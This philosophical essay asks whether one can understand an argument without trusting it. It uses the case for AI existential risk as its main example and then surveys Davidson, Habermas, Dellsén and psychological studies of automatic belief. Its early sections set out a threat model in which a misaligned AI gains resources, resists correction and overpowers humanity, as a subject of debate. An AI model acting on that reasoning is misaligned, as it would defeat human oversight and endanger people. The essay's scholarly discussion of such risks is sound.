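# Declining to trust an argument without misrepresenting it

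## What does it mean to distrust an argument that one understands?

A person distrusts an argument they understand when they can say what its premises are and how they support its conclusion, but still decline to become more confident that the conclusion is true. People do this with proofs of God's existence, with sales pitches and with tax reforms that look perfect on paper. Philosophers disagree about whether this is reasonable, and anyone who does it risks being suspected of not really understanding the argument. In the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, each side often says that the other has not understood its arguments.

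A reader can follow every step of an argument that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe, look for an error, find none, and remain about as unworried as before. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, came close to describing himself this way in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He gave a short version of the case, which is that an arbitrarily capable machine would be a great danger, and that a field that keeps improving will eventually build machines far more capable than people. "I agree with that chain of reasoning", he wrote. Yet he put the chance of doom at around 10%, and thought that estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong.

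One of his reasons was an ordinary objection. The chain of reasoning holds for machines of unlimited ability, but he doubted that it could justify claims about specific dangers in the near future. His other reasons did not identify a faulty step. He distrusted long inferences that rely on imprecise concepts. He thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for the danger, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against it. He also disliked the social pressure to agree.

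### The argument in four steps

The case for catastrophe has many versions. A simple one runs:

1. Companies will build AI that is more capable than people at nearly all tasks.
2. Present training methods do not reliably fix what goals such systems pursue.
3. A system whose goals conflict with ours has reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. A system that capable could succeed, so disaster is likely.

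*The Problem*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, gives a full statement of a similar argument. For step 1, they point to the stated aim of the leading AI companies and add that progress need not stop at the human level. Step 2 rests on how engineers make these systems. Engineers run a learning algorithm that adjusts a network until its outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it. The score measures only behaviour, so a system can score well while pursuing something other than what its makers intended. The researchers compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success. Humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, and later invented junk food.

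The analogy for step 3 is the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. In the same way, more resources would help a system pursue almost any goal, and a shutdown or a change of goal would get in the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For step 4, MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

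Finding no error in this argument means finding no step that one can show to be false or unsupported. Because the argument is not a deductive proof, a reader can find no error and still have considerable doubt about every step. A reader who gives each of the four steps a probability of 0.8, assuming the steps before it, should give all four together a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### Trusting a speaker and trusting an argument

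Trusting a speaker is simpler than trusting an argument. In an example from Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust*, one person looks out of the window and sees that it snowed last night, and another knows it only because the first one said so. Faulkner asks what justifies the second person's belief. Whatever the answer, the second person has examined only a reason to believe the speaker, not any reasons to think that it snowed.

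This kind of trust can change a person's view of AI risk without the four steps. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer describes a friend working in Berkeley who had come to believe that there was a roughly ten percent chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. The writer found this hard to believe, disliked several of the argument's best-known proponents, and admitted to probably not fully grasping the situation, but still raised their own estimate because the friend knew the field and had often been right before. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most non-technical people take such a figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction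 by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. People who are given only a number have no premises to examine, so they can only trust or distrust the person who gave it.

Trusting an argument means being willing to become more confident in its conclusion, partly by relying on steps one has not checked oneself. Dutilh Novaes maintains in *The role of trust in argumentation* that trust matters for arguments as well as for testimony. An argument is supposed to state its reasons, but a reader often can't check all of them herself. Step 2 of the four, for example, is a claim about training neural networks, which few readers have ever done. A reader who accepts the conclusion also trusts that words such as "goal" and "capable" keep the same meaning from one step to the next, and that there is no decisive objection nobody has found yet. She can decline to trust any of these points without thinking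 that anyone is lying to her. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Fear of persuasion*, the philosopher Agnes Callard tells the economist Robin Hanson that she fears being persuaded by him but does not suspect him of trying to mislead her.

Trust in an argument comes in degrees. Sempere distinguished the probability that an argument or model yields from the probability that a person holds all things considered, and suggested that forecasters also ask whether the model is roughly correct and how large the risk is if it is not. In symbols:

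P(catastrophe) = t × m + (1 − t) × b

Here m is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is a sound guide, b is the probability if it is not, and t is how likely the reader thinks it is that the argument is a sound guide. With invented values of 0.9 for m, 0.02 for b and 0.1 for t, the result is about 11%. A MIRI researcher and a sceptic can agree exactly on m, which depends on what the argument implies, and still be eighty percentage points apart because they disagree about t. The formula also allows for partial distrust. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* reports that the best-known popular version of the argument increased the reviewer's worry but "definitely did not convince" them.

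### Understanding, accepting, refuting, representing

Understanding an argument means being able to state its premises, how its proponents take them to support the conclusion, and what would count against it. People most often lack the last of these. None of the three requires believing the argument. *Trust and the epistemic goods* (Cardiff University, 2025), an essay on how we come to understand the world through other people's accounts of it, likens taking up such an account to putting on a new pair of glasses, because one has to be able to use the account, which is different from believing it. The essay is about accounts like Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, but the point also applies to arguments. A reader can use the four steps to work out what MIRI's researchers expect to happen, and what would surprise them, without sharing their expectations.

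People can also trust a claim they don't understand. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, imagines someone who reads in an expert's book on Taoism that "you cannot get a shi without having a cheng". The reader has no idea what a shi or a cheng is, but takes the sentence to be true on the expert's authority.

Accepting a claim can mean taking it as true or using it as a basis for further reasoning, and a person can do the second without the first. Engel draws on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who holds that someone accepts a claim by adopting a policy of using it as a premise in some context, whether or not they feel it to be true. A defence lawyer, for example, can accept in court that her client is innocent while believing him guilty. On Engel's account, belief is involuntary, comes in degrees and does not change with the setting, whereas this sort of acceptance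 is voluntary, all-or-nothing and tied to an occasion. A doubter can therefore accept the four steps temporarily to see where they lead. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, later distinguished acceptance for the sake of truth from acceptance for practical ends, and only the first would trouble someone who wants to understand an argument and stay unconvinced.

To refute an argument is to show which premise or inference fails. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tries to do this for step 3. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, even if power is useful for most goals, it does not follow that most intelligent agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.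 The argument needs that last claim, and Thorstad finds that its leading defences do not establish it.

Whether he succeeds is open to dispute. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines what it takes to be the strongest objections to step 3 and still holds that the argument deserves to be taken seriously. In particular, it doubts that an AI would gain too little by seizing a great deal of power rather than a moderate amount. Thorstad also relies on a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o refused, for good moral reasons, to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. MIRI's researchers hold that a system can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values, and if they are right, the conversation proves little. Still, Thorstad has told his opponents which step he thinks fails. By contrast, Philip Ball charges in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI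 industry itself imposed the story of destruction by AI. If true, this is a reason to be suspicious of the people who spread the argument, but it does not identify a step that fails.

Representing an argument accurately means stating it as its proponents hold it, keeping their premises, the connection they see between those premises and the conclusion, and the strength of the conclusion. A straw man fails this standard because it distorts the argument into a version that is easier to attack. An outsider meets the standard most convincingly by passing an ideological Turing test, in which people who hold the view mistake the outsider's statement for one of their own.

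### Four combinations

A person may trust an argument or distrust it, and may represent it accurately or inaccurately. All four combinations occur.

Jacob Tsimerman trusts the argument and knows it well. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Tsimerman and Andrew Critch have written a paper that classifies the ways it might do so.

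Science fiction encourages people to trust an argument while representing it inaccurately. The Future of Life Institute (2015) called it a cliché that machines will gain consciousness and try to destroy us, and explained that the real concern requires neither malevolence nor consciousness. Someone who fears AI because she expects computers to become conscious and hate their makers agrees with MIRI's conclusion, but if she explained the danger to a friend, she would give a different argument from MIRI's.

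Doubters make the same mistake in reverse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the idea that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) must be conscious to pose a threat. Gowers describes a related error of his own. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us. But step 3 requires only a system that keeps steering towards an outcome, as Stockfish does, and nothing like human desire. Gowers now calls his objections at the time "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and have well-known rejoinders. He argued honestly, but he did not yet know what counts against the argument.

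Thorstad distrusts the argument but represents it accurately. Before criticizing it, he sets out a leading version, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in six premises. A footnote discloses his two changes: he added labels, and he states each premise on its own, where Carlsmith makes it conditional on the ones before. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is more generous. The reviewer is not persuaded by Yudkowsky's book, but calls its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience and would happily recommend it. Both critics have objections, though, and it is harder to defend a reader who finds no flaw in an argument and still isn't persuaded.

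### A permission and a duty

The defence of that reader is that she may reject an argument she has not refuted, but must describe it accurately. The permission means only that remaining unconvinced does not by itself make her irrational. It cannot be a licence to choose her beliefs if Engel is right that nobody can believe at will, and particular refusals may still be lazy or self-serving. The duty applies to what she tells other people, which she does control. When Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", he was criticising Pinker's conduct, and that criticism could be fair or unfair whichever of them is right about the risk.

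The permission to distrust an argument and the duty to describe it accurately are compatible because of separability, the claim that a person can fully understand an argument without trusting it. Describing an argument accurately and knowingly requires understanding it. If understanding always produced trust, everyone able to carry out the duty would already be persuaded, and only people who had not understood the argument could use the permission. Separability still allows understanding to move people. Gowers, for example, has taken the danger more seriously since he began reading about it. Separability requires only that someone could read as much, understand it as well, and not be moved.

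This position faces three challenges. One is that understanding an argument leads to accepting it. Gowers remembers being told that nobody can read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it. If this were true of arguments in general, there would be no informed sceptics, because everyone who understood an argument would accept it.

Another objection is that it is irrational to reject an argument without refuting it. A MIRI researcher could ask our reader why her t is 0.1 and not 0.5. If she can't point to a weak step, she may have chosen the number that lets her keep her original opinion.

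The remaining objection is that people may not manage to combine distrust with accuracy, even if the two are compatible in principle. Distrust affects what people bother to read. Gowers put off learning about AI risk partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow, so he came to his conversation with Yudkowsky with objections that had been answered long before. Sempere had spent years around the people he was criticising, yet he warned readers that he was largely reacting to his own "imperfectly digested understanding" of a worldview from 2016 to 2019, one that perhaps nobody still held.

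## Does understanding an argument commit you to accepting it?

The warning that nobody can read *Animal Liberation* and go on eating meat is about a single book, but some philosophers have defended the far more general claim that understanding other people involves agreeing with much of what they say, or at least judging their reasons. Some psychologists hold that people believe every sentence at the moment they understand it. If either claim were true without qualification, separability would be very hard to defend.

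### Davidson and the principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we cannot understand people without taking them to be mostly right. He starts from an interpreter who has no dictionary and can observe only which sentences people hold true, and when. For example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. Whether he holds the sentence true depends on what it means and what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter knows neither. She could work out either one from the other, so she has to start with an assumption about one of them. Following Davidson's principle of charity, she assumes that Kurt and his neighbours mostly believe what is true, as far as she can judge, and chooses the translation that best fits this assumption.

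Davidson thought an interpreter had to be charitable. If she allowed Kurt to be wrong about nearly everything, she would have no grounds for preferring one translation to another, or for thinking that his noises expressed beliefs. The same problem comes up between people who share a language. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails by and your companion admires the handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each.) Your companion may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

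An opponent of separability could build on this as follows:

1. To understand people, we must take them to be right about most things.
2. To understand an argument, we must understand the people who make it.
3. So to understand an argument, we must take most of it to be right.

The conclusion does not follow, because "most things" in the first line covers everything the speakers believe, including that rain is wet and that chess has rules, and an argument is a tiny part of that. Davidson doubted that anyone could usefully count beliefs, but a rough count shows the scale. A sceptic who attributes a thousand beliefs to a MIRI researcher, and rejects the four steps along with a dozen beliefs that support them, still agrees with the researcher on more than 98% of the thousand.

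Davidson's view even explains how such a disagreement is possible. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asked whether ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat had a belief about the earth, given how few of our other beliefs about it they shared. People need enough true beliefs about something for a mistaken belief to be about that thing. In the same way, a sceptic and a MIRI researcher can disagree about whether a capable AI would resist being shut down only because they agree about what computers are and what shutting one down involves.

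Charity does limit how a sceptic can describe her opponents. If her version of the argument has MIRI's researchers getting something obvious wrong, she has probably misread them, just as you would misread your companion if you assumed he could not see the mast. When Gowers objected that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, he could have first asked whether Yudkowsky meant the same thing by "want".

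### Habermas on judging reasons

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tied understanding to the reasons a speaker gives. He held that we understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable. He imagines a professor who asks a seminar participant for a glass of water. The participant could refuse because the nearest tap is too far away, because he is not the professor's employee, or because he suspects that the professor only wants to make him look bad. These objections dispute, in turn, the request's claims about the facts, about what is proper and about the professor's sincerity. The participant understands the request because he knows what would count for or against each claim.

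This part of the account is compatible with separability, because a participant who refuses the request on one of these grounds shows that he has understood it. The difficulty comes with the next part, which is roughly as follows. To know what makes a claim acceptable, one has to know the reasons the speaker could offer for it. A reason, unlike a mere cause of someone's opinion, can be good or bad, so anyone who treats it as a reason has to consider how good it is. An interpreter can judge this only by her own standards, so she cannot set out another person's reasons while staying entirely neutral about them.

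Thomas McCarthy, who translated the book into English, objected that an interpreter can work out why people find a reason convincing without deciding whether it is a good one. Anthropologists seem to do this regularly. In the 1920s E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. He learned how they explained contradictory answers, such as by a broken taboo or by witchcraft. He also ran his own household by the oracle, and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew. Habermas could reply that Evans-Pritchard was not neutral, since he also wrote that witches as the Azande conceived of them could not exist. Even so, he understood the reasons and judged them to be bad, which separability allows.

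Habermas himself allows for our reader, who finds no flaw in the argument but is not persuaded. He says that we understand reasons to the extent that we understand why they are sound, why they are not, or why nobody can yet decide. The reader can take the last position, which lets her judge a reason without accepting it. She can say, for example, that step 3 would be a good reason to worry if present training methods produced systems that pursue goals consistently, but that she cannot tell whether they do.

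Habermas does exclude an interpreter who treats the argument only as a symptom. Someone who explains MIRI's views by the social life of Berkeley may be right about Berkeley, but has not yet said how the premises support the conclusion. By Habermas's standard and the definition of understanding used here, that person does not yet understand the argument.

### Boghossian, Williamson and the word "if"

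Some inferences seem impossible to refuse. Given that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, anyone who knows what "if" means seems bound to conclude that the match is off. Logicians call this form of inference modus ponens.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian built a theory on this thought in *Blind Reasoning* (2003). He asks how people can be justified in using modus ponens when any argument for it would have to rely on it somewhere. He answers that having the concept "if" consists partly in being disposed to reason this way. Someone without that disposition could not even wonder whether the rule is a good one, because she would have no thoughts containing "if". People can therefore reason by the rule blamelessly, even without an independent argument for it.

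This threatens separability because it makes some acceptance a condition of understanding. But the threat is small even if Boghossian is right. His account covers a few basic inferences, and it concerns the move from premises to conclusion, not the premises. A reader who grants all of MIRI's premises, and grants that disaster is likely if they are true, would have to be disposed to conclude that disaster is likely. She can understand "if" without granting the premises, however. Step 2, for example, is a claim about what training does to a neural network, and people can learn what "training" and "network" mean without forming an opinion about that claim.

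There is also a good case that Boghossian is wrong about the basic inferences. He discusses the philosopher Michael Dummett's example of "Boche", an old insult for Germans. On Dummett's account, people who use the word infer "he is a Boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is a Boche". If understanding the word required a disposition to make these inferences, and that disposition gave people a right to make them, everyone who understood the word would be entitled to conclude that Germans are cruel. Boghossian avoids this result by denying that defective concepts like this one give any such right. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further and argues that understanding the word doesn't require the disposition, because people who would never make the inferences understand it perfectly well.

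In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson extends the point even to the trivial sentence "every vixen is a vixen". He describes two native speakers of English who reject it. Peter thinks it implies that there is at least one vixen. Because of an elaborate conspiracy theory, he also believes that foxes have never existed, so he considers the sentence false. Stephen accepts that foxes exist but has a theory about vague words. He thinks "this is a vixen" is neither true nor false of some remote ancestors of today's foxes, because they were borderline cases. On the logic he favours, "if this is a vixen, it is a vixen" is then not true of them either, so "every vixen is a vixen" is not true.

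Williamson thinks that both men are wrong but that both know English. They use "every" and "vixen" as other people do in almost all conversations, they can explain what they are denying, and other speakers can argue with them about it. Their mistakes are about biology and logic, not about what the words mean.

Modus ponens has a real opponent as well. The American logician Vann McGee proposed a counterexample in 1985 based on the presidential election of 1980. Shortly before the vote, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe two things:

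- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

In McGee's example, modus ponens gives the conclusion "if Reagan does not win, Anderson will". Yet anyone who had read the polls would have expected Carter to win if Reagan did not. Many philosophers think McGee's diagnosis is mistaken, but nobody seriously suggests that he doesn't understand the word "if".

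A defender of Boghossian can answer that Peter, Stephen and McGee still feel the pull of the inferences they reject, and have only trained themselves to override it. That may be true at first, but people who have lived with an unusual theory for twenty years can lose the inclination altogether, and it would be odd to say that on some particular day they stopped understanding a word they went on using successfully. A defender can also point out that McGee accepts modus ponens in ordinary cases, such as the one about the match. A person who rejected every inference involving "if" would indeed probably not count as understanding the word. This leaves a requirement like Davidson's, that a speaker agree with the rest of us in most uses of a word, but she doesn't have to accept any particular sentence or inference.

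### The mechanic and the con man

Peter and Stephen understand a sentence they reject. But an argument for AI risk is usually a whole account of how a catastrophe would come about. It is less obvious that a person can understand how something works through an account she has no reason to believe. Dellsén, in *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, argues that she can.

Dellsén's main example is Bernie, a retired car mechanic who reads in the local paper that a convicted con man is coming to town. The article includes the man's photograph and advises readers not to believe a word he says. The next day, the man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house. Bernie recognises him, stays indoors and listens to his description of how the car behaved. The description happens to be accurate, and Bernie correctly diagnoses a broken timing belt. He is not justified in believing the diagnosis,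 because it rests entirely on the word of a known con man. Yet Dellsén thinks Bernie clearly understands what is wrong with the car.

The example works because the newspaper article is relevant to whether Bernie should believe the man but not to how cars break down. Dellsén gives a general method for constructing such cases, which is to start with someone who understands a thing and add evidence that removes her justification for believing the explanation but plays no part in it. Her understanding doesn't change. Philosophers call evidence like the article an undercutting defeater, because it stops the con man's testimony from supporting the diagnosis. A rebutting defeater would be a direct reason to think the diagnosis false, such as news that the car had just had a new timing belt.

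A sceptic about AI risk can have the same two kinds of evidence against the four steps. Sempere's observation that one small community produced most of the arguments for the danger is undercutting evidence. It lowers t, the probability that the argument is a sound guide, but it is not part of the argument and gives no direct reason to expect things to go well. The sceptic can know it and still understand the argument as well as she did before.

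Critics of the Bernie example point out that he lacks justification both for his diagnosis and for believing that the car behaved as the con man described, so he has no good reason to think there is anything to explain. They compare him to a man who knows that somebody has drugged him and who hallucinates a glass smashing on his kitchen floor, where, by luck, a real glass has just smashed. The man knows exactly how falling glasses break, but most people would hesitate to say that he understands why this one broke. The critics argue that if he doesn't, Bernie doesn't understand what happened to the car either.

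The comparison has some force, but it affects separability less than it affects Dellsén's view. Dellsén and his critics disagree about what it takes to understand an event in the world, and understanding an argument or an account takes less. Bernie can state what the con man told him, say how it points to the timing belt, and name a discovery that would count against it, such as an intact belt. He could do all this even if the whole story were a lie and the car were in perfect order. The critics accept that he grasps the connection between the description and the diagnosis, and understanding an argument requires grasping that connection.

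Dellsén's second example is meant to show that understanding does not require belief. Carrie is a leading string theorist in a world where string theory is true. She uses the theory to explain physical phenomena as well as anybody, but she doubts the methods behind it and does not feel that it is even approximately true. She accepts it in Cohen's sense, as the defence lawyer accepts that her client is innocent. Dellsén thinks Carrie would still understand her world even if she believed the theory was false, as long as she still accepted it for the purpose of explanation.

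Critics find this unstable because this sort of acceptance is tied to a particular setting. Carrie presumably stops treating string theory as given when she goes home, and it would be strange if she stopped understanding physics every evening. They suggest that the theory may only have helped her reach other claims that she does believe, and that her understanding consists of those claims. Someone who adopts MIRI's premises for an afternoon to see where they lead doesn't face this difficulty. When she goes back to her own opinions in the evening, she keeps the ability to say what follows from the premises and what would undermine them.

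The sceptic's task is also easier because people can understand a mistaken argument. A historian of chemistry can know precisely why eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and why they gave it up, although there is no phlogiston. By contrast, on Dellsén's view, people understand a phenomenon only if their account of it is at least approximately true. If the four steps are badly wrong, nobody, including MIRI, understands the future of AI by means of them.

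### What kind of trust understanding needs

Someone who doubts an argument still needs to trust the person making it to some extent. The Cardiff University essay, which draws on work by the philosopher Federica Malfatti, begins with an apparent conflict between trust and understanding. If I believe my doctor when she tells me that vaccines are safe, I seem to give up trying to find out why, and if I understood why, I would not need to trust her. The essay resolves this conflict by distinguishing between believing an account and being able to use it. My doctor invites me to believe a statement, whereas someone who offers an explanation invites me to take it seriously as a resource for further inquiry, even if it is not strictly true. Scientists often use idealised models in this way, knowing that they are false in some respects.

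Taking an argument seriously in this way does not yet mean trusting it, but the reader does take a chance that the effort will be worthwhile. She has to suppose that an obscure paragraph probably has a point, and that a step she has not seen may fill an apparent gap. If she refuses to suppose even this much, she will stop at the first difficulty. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, suggests that we can check a source after we have gained understanding from it. If so, a sceptic can read an argument generously and still apply strict standards when she decides whether to accept it.

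### Do people believe what they read as they read it?

All of this assumes that a reader can take in a claim first and decide about it afterwards. René Descartes thought people can and should do this. Baruch Spinoza thought they should but cannot, because to understand an idea is already to believe it. The American psychologist Daniel Gilbert turned Spinoza's view into a theory of how the mind works. On the "Spinozan" model, people understand and believe a statement in a single step, and may then "unbelieve" it in a second step that takes effort. On the "Cartesian" model, they understand it first and accept or reject it later. The models differ in what they predict when people are interrupted. If Spinoza was right, people who lack the time or attention for the second step should go on believing things they know to be false.

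Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 with a study that they presented as research on language learning. Participants read statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "a tica is a fox". Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and the word "true" or "false" followed it. On some trials a tone sounded and participants had to respond to it as fast as they could, which interrupted them just as they were taking in whether the statement was true. Later the researchers asked them which statements had been true. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in *Believe It or Not*, give the percentages of correct answers:

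| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |

The interruption considerably impaired memory for false statements but not for true ones. The Spinozan model predicts this because, in that model, people go back to believing a false statement when it loses its label.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then asked whether the false information would also affect decisions. In the three experiments of *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), participants read false information about a criminal defendant or a college student, some while distracted or under time pressure. Afterwards they recommended a sentence for the defendant or said how much they liked the student. Distracted or hurried participants used the false information in their judgements. Details that made the crime look worse led to longer sentences, and excusing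 details led to shorter ones, although the crime report had marked both as false.

These experiments are ingenious, but the Hopi statements are peculiar in that learning one is false tells you almost nothing. If a tica is not a fox, it could still be any of countless other things. The only way to remember this is to remember the original sentence with the label "false", and the label is easy to forget. Many everyday statements do tell us something when they are false. If it is false that George owns a television, George is an unusual person, and we can remember that directly.

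Hasson and colleagues tested this in 2005. Twenty Princeton undergraduates saw faces, each with a statement marked as true or false of that person, and sometimes had to classify a tone as high or low immediately afterwards. The researchers reproduced Gilbert's result for statements that were uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". For statements that were informative when false, the interruption did not affect how well participants remembered that they were false.

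In a second experiment, sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was an English word. People are faster at this when something they have just read has brought the word to mind. The students took 626 milliseconds on average when the statement was marked true, 721 when it was marked false, and 698 when they did not yet know which it was. If people automatically believed statements of unknown truth, the times for true and unknown statements should have been about the same. However, the samples were small, and the design had no comparison with an unrelated statement, so it cannot rule out a weaker automatic tendency to believe.

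English speakers also have no idea whether a statement about Hopi vocabulary is likely to be true, whereas most claims people meet in life sound more or less plausible from the start. On Gilbert's theory this difference should not matter at first, because belief comes before evaluation. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements of varying plausibility, registering their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. The bias towards truth did not hold for implausible statements, which participants seemed to register as false from the beginning.

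This matters for arguments about AI because many people find the conclusion that machines may kill everyone wildly implausible when they first hear it. If the result carries over, such readers may at first disbelieve the conclusion and need extra effort to believe it.

### Memory or guessing?

People who have forgotten whether a statement was true have to guess, and a tendency to guess "true" looks exactly like a tendency to believe. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, separated these tendencies in a preregistered experiment with 208 participants. Each participant read 60 claims about invented brands, such as that Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives. A green badge marked a claim as true and a red one marked it as false, while some claims had no badge. One group saw 36 claims with green badges and 12 with red, and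 the other group saw the reverse. Participants later had to say which claims they had seen and what badge each had carried.

The researchers used a statistical model that treats a correct answer as the result of either memory or luck. For a claim that a participant recognises, it amounts to this:

P(correct) = d + (1 − d) × f × g

Here d is the probability that she remembers the badge, f is the probability that she guesses there was one if she does not remember, and g is the probability that she then guesses the right colour. The table gives the estimates of d and the percentages of correct answers calculated by putting all the estimates into the formula.

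| | Group that saw mostly true claims | Group that saw mostly false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for "true" badges (d) | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Memory for "false" badges (d) | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Correct answers, "true" badges | 76% | 69% |
| Correct answers, "false" badges | 73% | 81% |

Nadarevic and Bell point out that the Spinozan model predicts better memory for "false" labels than for "true" ones because, on that model, the mind labels only falsehoods. They found no significant difference in memory for the two labels in either group. Participants who had seen mostly false claims guessed "false" more often, so a psychologist who looked only at the second group's correct answers might wrongly conclude that people are naturally inclined to disbelieve.

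Nobody interrupted the participants in that study, so it does not repeat the crucial part of Gilbert's design. Nadarevic and Erdfelder did interrupt theirs in 2019. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) reports that distraction in the 2019 study impaired memory for both true and false labels when the statements were trivia. When they were nonsense statements of the Hopi kind, it impaired memory only for true labels, the reverse of what Gilbert found. The paper also describes an experiment by Street and Kingstone in which the bias towards truth disappeared once participants could answer "unsure". A test that offers only "true" and "false" gives people no way to show that they can withhold judgement.

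### Recent evidence for the Spinozan view

The theory still has defenders, and some newer findings support them. For *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 70 people while they played a kind of shell game. The researchers led participants to believe that an object was hidden in a certain place, to hope that it was there, or merely to think about it being there. When participants thought about a location without believing the object was there, activity rose in the right inferior frontal gyrus, part of the frontal lobe. The researchers interpret this as the brain holding back a belief that would otherwise form by default.

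The scans fit that interpretation but do not prove it. Someone who keeps an imagined location apart from the real one may have to hold back a response to the imagined one even if she never for an instant believed it was real. If the Spinozan interpretation is correct, the experiment measured the effort of considering an idea without believing it, and everyone who supplied the data succeeded in doing so.

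*Illusory implications* comes closer to arguments than any of the other experiments, because it tests how premises affect belief in what they imply. Psychologists have long known that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, mention a study in which repetition raised ratings even for "The Earth is a perfect square". Familiarity could explain that effect. But in the three preregistered experiments of *Illusory implications*, participants rated statements they had not seen, after seeing only premises that bore on them. One false premise was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. People who had seen it in passing gave different ratings to the statement that the race continued during the two world wars. Premises raised the ratings of statements they supported and lowered those of statements they contradicted. Familiarity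 should only raise ratings, so the researchers conclude, with Gilbert, that people believe what they read by default.

This does qualify separability. It suggests that reading someone's premises can shift a person's opinion about their consequences before she has decided whether to accept them. People who have to argue for the other side may shift as well. A sceptic who reads a great deal about AI risk should not assume that her opinions will change only when she decides to change them. But participants came across these premises incidentally and had no particular reason to doubt them or to care. The effect is a change in average ratings of obscure facts, and it does not show what happens when someone deliberately examines a claim she knows is disputed.

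Other evidence suggests that doubt can be as quick as belief. *More than true or false* describes a task in which people read simple sentences one word at a time and judge only whether the last word is spelled correctly. They take longer to answer "yes" when the sentence is false, although its truth is irrelevant to the task. Other researchers found similar delays when people judged the grammar of sentences that conflicted with their own opinions, such as their views on whether the internet has made people more isolated. Readers apparently compare sentences with what they already think as they read, and cannot entirely stop themselves.

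### From a sentence to a verdict

But even if Gilbert was right about every sentence, his theory concerns a state that may last only a second or two. *Biased by our imaginings* points out that, on this view, anyone who reads "dogs are made of paper" briefly believes it, and has usually revised the belief by the end of the sentence. The paper objects that this is not what people ordinarily mean by belief, and that calling the state a belief therefore explains less than it seems to. Whatever we call it, a reader who has this kind of belief about MIRI's conclusion also has it about paper dogs, and we can't infer from it what she will think tomorrow.

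Believing a claim momentarily on reading it also doesn't settle which of two opposing arguments to accept. A Spinozan reader believes each step of MIRI's case as she reads it. When she then reads Thorstad's paper, she believes, sentence by sentence, that step 3 does not establish what it needs to. If understanding alone settled the matter, she would agree with whichever side she had read last. To form a settled opinion she has to compare the two arguments, which takes more than understanding them.

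Defenders of the Spinozan view agree that people can understand an argument and reject it. Porot and Mandelbaum think that belief is automatic, but they also describe a separate rejection mechanism that checks whether a claim is plausible, whether it fits with what the person already believes and whether its source is reliable. This mechanism works poorly when a person is distracted, but a reader with time and a quiet room can use it. According to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), the psychologist Ruth Mayo proposes that people can deliberately pause before accepting or rejecting a claim, and can learn to do so by making accuracy their priority. The paper adds that this takes expertise, which many readers of a technical argument do not have.

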